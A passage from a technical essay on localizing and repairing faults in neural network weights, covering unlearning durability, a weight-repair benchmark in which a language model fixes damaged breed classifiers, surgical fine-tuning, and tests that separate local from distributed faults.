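A correction may be less durable if it changes weights other than those that hold the fault. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) inserted personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with one and seven billion parameters. They then scored how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, while a method given the locations of those weights scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO removed the addresses from the model's answers nearly as well.

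The researchers then trained the models further on other personal details and asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times. The method with the correct location leaked the fewest addresses, as one would expect if the other methods had mostly suppressed the information instead of removing it. However, it also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant.

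Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified hundreds of weight vectors in ordinary language models that each encode a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Destroying a vector, however, removed the associated knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover.

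These results suggest that Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from targeting the correct location because they tested the models right after unlearning, when suppression and removal can look alike. Similarly, a patch to the traffic-sign network might work only until the next routine update, after which the old errors would return.

### A classifier trained on wrong names

The Weight Engineering Benchmark of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani includes a fault whose cause and extent are known. They damaged animal-breed classifiers by training them on wrong names, which changed only the last two layers. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, had to repair those layers without photographs or a copy of the healthy weights. It could add a correction of rank at most 12 to each layer. A repair passed only if the network's accuracy was within 8 percentage points of the healthy network's, with a margin for sampling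 error, both over all 12 breeds and over the four whose names had stayed correct.

The researchers saved the same ten networks at five stages of the faulty training. One round used every wrongly named photograph once.

| Rounds of faulty training | Repaired by GPT-6 Astra | Repaired by at least one of three programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
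| 4 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 8 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The middle column looks like a local fault becoming a distributed one. The language model mainly removed a uniform shift from each row of weights, and that shift accounted for less and less of the damage as the faulty training went on.

The last column shows that much of the decline came from the repairs rather than the networks. GPT-6 Astra had written the three programs for networks it repaired successfully. They removed the shift and also raised the output weights of the six breeds whose photographs had been mislabeled. When run unchanged on all the networks, they repaired eight of ten after four rounds, while GPT-6 Astra's own attempts had repaired one. An engineer couldn't count on doing as well, because the column counts a network as repaired if any of the three programs passed the hidden test.

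GPT-6 Astra never ran a repaired network before submitting it, although the rules allowed up to 50 runs, and its corrections were usually too small. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani showed that a permitted method could have succeeded in 23 of its 37 failures. In a related set of tasks with three groups of confused breeds, it repaired 4 of ten networks after 2 rounds of faulty training, 3 after 4 rounds, 4 after 8 and none after 12, so its success did not fall steadily as faulty training increased. When the researchers compared eight language models on hard examples of this kind of repair, only a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded.

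Whether this fault counts as local depends on the scale. It is confined to two layers, and a low-rank correction to those layers can remove most of its effect. But it involves many weights within those layers, so a patch to a dozen weights would be poorly suited to repairing it. An engineer who calls a fault local should say whether that means a few weights, a few units, a low-rank change or a layer.

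In another task in the benchmark, a known symmetry made it possible to identify damaged weights with confidence. The researchers constructed networks whose output stays the same when the inputs are reordered in certain ways, then overwrote four to nine hidden units. Healthy units in such a network come in groups that mirror one another. GPT-6 Astra was given the reorderings and the number of damaged units. It found the units that fitted no group and rebuilt them from their partners, succeeding on all 34 networks that counted toward its score. The symmetry let it recognize a faulty unit without relying on whether changing the unit corrected the output, but ordinary trained networks rarely offer such a rule.

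### When the best layer depends on what changed

Sometimes the network fails because its inputs have changed since training (a distribution shift). *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapted networks by training only some of their layers. Across seven tasks and three types of shift, training a well-chosen subset matched or beat the usual approaches, and the best subset depended on the type of shift. For blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, training only the first few layers worked best.

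"Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" proves that, in an idealized two-layer network, training only the first layer can work better than training both. The paper explains that adjusting more weights on a small dataset can erase more of what the network had learned, and that which knowledge is worth protecting depends on how the new data differ from the original training data.

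A patch can work best at a layer that was not at fault. Suppose a new camera swaps red and blue. Exchanging the network's first-layer weights for those two colors restores every answer, although the old weights were right for the old camera. The patch works well at that layer because the correction is simple there. The results on foggy digits fit this pattern only partly. Patching the earlier of two layers did less damage to performance on clear digits but corrected slightly fewer foggy ones.

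More recently, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of changing selected weights to another problem, removing the influence of unwanted training data, which can include mislabeled examples. They report strong results from combining a better way of choosing the weights with existing unlearning algorithms. This is some evidence that the choice of weights can matter, even if no single choice is necessary.

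Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also had GPT-6 Astra adapt breed classifiers to altered photographs without seeing any. It succeeded on 10, 10, 8 and 7 out of 10 networks at four increasing levels of alteration. The first layer can undo a change of colors exactly, but blur and noise destroy detail, which no weight change can restore. So when a patch for blurred stop signs works poorly, the reason may be information missing from the photographs rather than a local or distributed fault in the network.

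### Tests that separate the explanations

No single experiment settles where a fault lies, but several can rule out some of the explanations:

| Test | Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patch other sites | Only the chosen site works | The fault is there, or its effects all pass through there |
| | Many small sites work equally well | A small repair exists, but its success doesn't locate the fault |
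| | Only changing a large share of the weights works | A distributed fault |
| Locate the fault from different samples of failures | The same weights each time, but others for unrelated failures | A shared local cause |
| | The same weights for every kind of failure | Weights with a strong general influence |
| | Different weights each time | A distributed fault, several causes or unreliable localization |
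| Test on unseen failures | Most corrected, with few new errors | A shared cause that the patch addresses |
| | Few corrected | Memorized examples, too few examples or no shared cause |
| Add more failures | The patch stops growing | A shared cause |
| | The patch keeps growing | Separate corrections or a distributed fault |
| Try to prove that a layer can't be repaired | Proof for one layer | The repair must involve another layer |
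| | Proof for every layer separately | The repair must involve several layers |
| Train the patched network further | The failures stay corrected | Removal of the fault |
| | The failures return | A patch that only made up for the fault |

To compare a patch with patches at other sites, the engineer should use the same repair set, number of changed weights and held-out inputs for all of them. The engineer should also tune the search separately for each site, because random heads looked useless to Wang and Veitch until they optimized the edits. If time is short, the engineer will learn more by searching five sites carefully than by searching fifty carelessly.

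**Overlap between samples.** If a method twice picks k of N weights at random, the two choices share k²/N weights on average. For RepTran and the variant of Arachne that changed equally many weights, k is 472 and N is 4.7 million, so chance predicts an overlap of only about 0.05 weights, which is easy to exceed. In the median comparison, the two choices shared about 109 weights but still differed on most of the 472.

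The engineer can make a better comparison by running the localization on several samples of misread stop signs, then on equally large samples of unrelated errors, and checking whether the chosen weights overlap more for the stop signs. Arachne's choices, for example, overlapped more for cats labeled as dogs than for mixed errors. Without this comparison, the engineer could mistake generally important weights for faulty ones. Chang and colleagues, for instance, found neurons that serve several memorized passages.

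**Unseen failures** are most informative when they differ from the repair set in ways that shouldn't matter. In the tiny network, more failures with x₂ = 0 would never distinguish the two patches. For stop signs, the engineer might repair errors on daytime photographs and test on errors at dusk, if there is reason to think both have the same cause. This test still needs the threshold-shift control.

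To test how the patch grows, the engineer finds the fewest weights that must change to correct, say, 90% of 10 failures while breaking no more than 1% of the protected inputs, then repeats this with 20, 40 and 80 failures. If one small fault causes all the failures, the number of weights should soon level off. If each failure needs its own correction, the number should keep rising, as with REASSURE, which corrected almost nothing beyond the digits it was given.

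This means little unless the patch has far fewer weights than there are failures, because a patch with as many weights as failures can usually fit them whatever their cause. A curve for mixed failures provides a baseline. The number of protected inputs should grow with the number of failures. Otherwise, a small patch could correct the failures by crudely shifting outputs toward "stop".

Proving that no change to a given weight can repair the network helps locate the fault, as the tiny network shows. The damaged unit outputs 2 for both (4, 0) and (1, 1.5), but the correct answers are A and B. No outgoing weight can separate two identical values, so the engineer can rule out that weight without searching. Changing the weight on x₂ can't fix (4, 0), because x₂ is zero there. Only the weight on x₁ remains, and any value above 0.75 and up to 1.5 gives the correct answer for both inputs.

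For larger networks, a solver can prove that no repair exists within a given layer, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do. Such a proof covers only the changes that the method allows, and APRNN does not allow changes that switch units on or off. One mislabeled photograph among the protected inputs can also make a repairable layer look unrepairable, so the engineer should check which constraints conflict. Finding a repair is much weaker evidence about where the fault lies than proving that none exists, because almost any layer can fit a short list of failures.

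The engineer continues training the patched network on ordinary photographs, without the repaired failures, and then tests those failures again. The unpatched network gets the same training for comparison, because this training alone may correct some of the failures. If the errors return in the patched network, that suggests the patch had only offset them, but further training can also damage a genuine repair.

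The tests can give conflicting results. Suppose patches to three different layers each correct most unseen stop-sign failures, the chosen weights vary from sample to sample, and the patch stops growing at about 15 weights. The failures then probably share a cause that the engineer can correct from several places, but these results don't show which of those places, if any, contains the fault. If the patch instead grows with every batch of failures, and only retraining a whole layer corrects unseen ones, a distributed fault is the better explanation, provided that the failures are related and the search has succeeded on a planted fault of similar difficulty.
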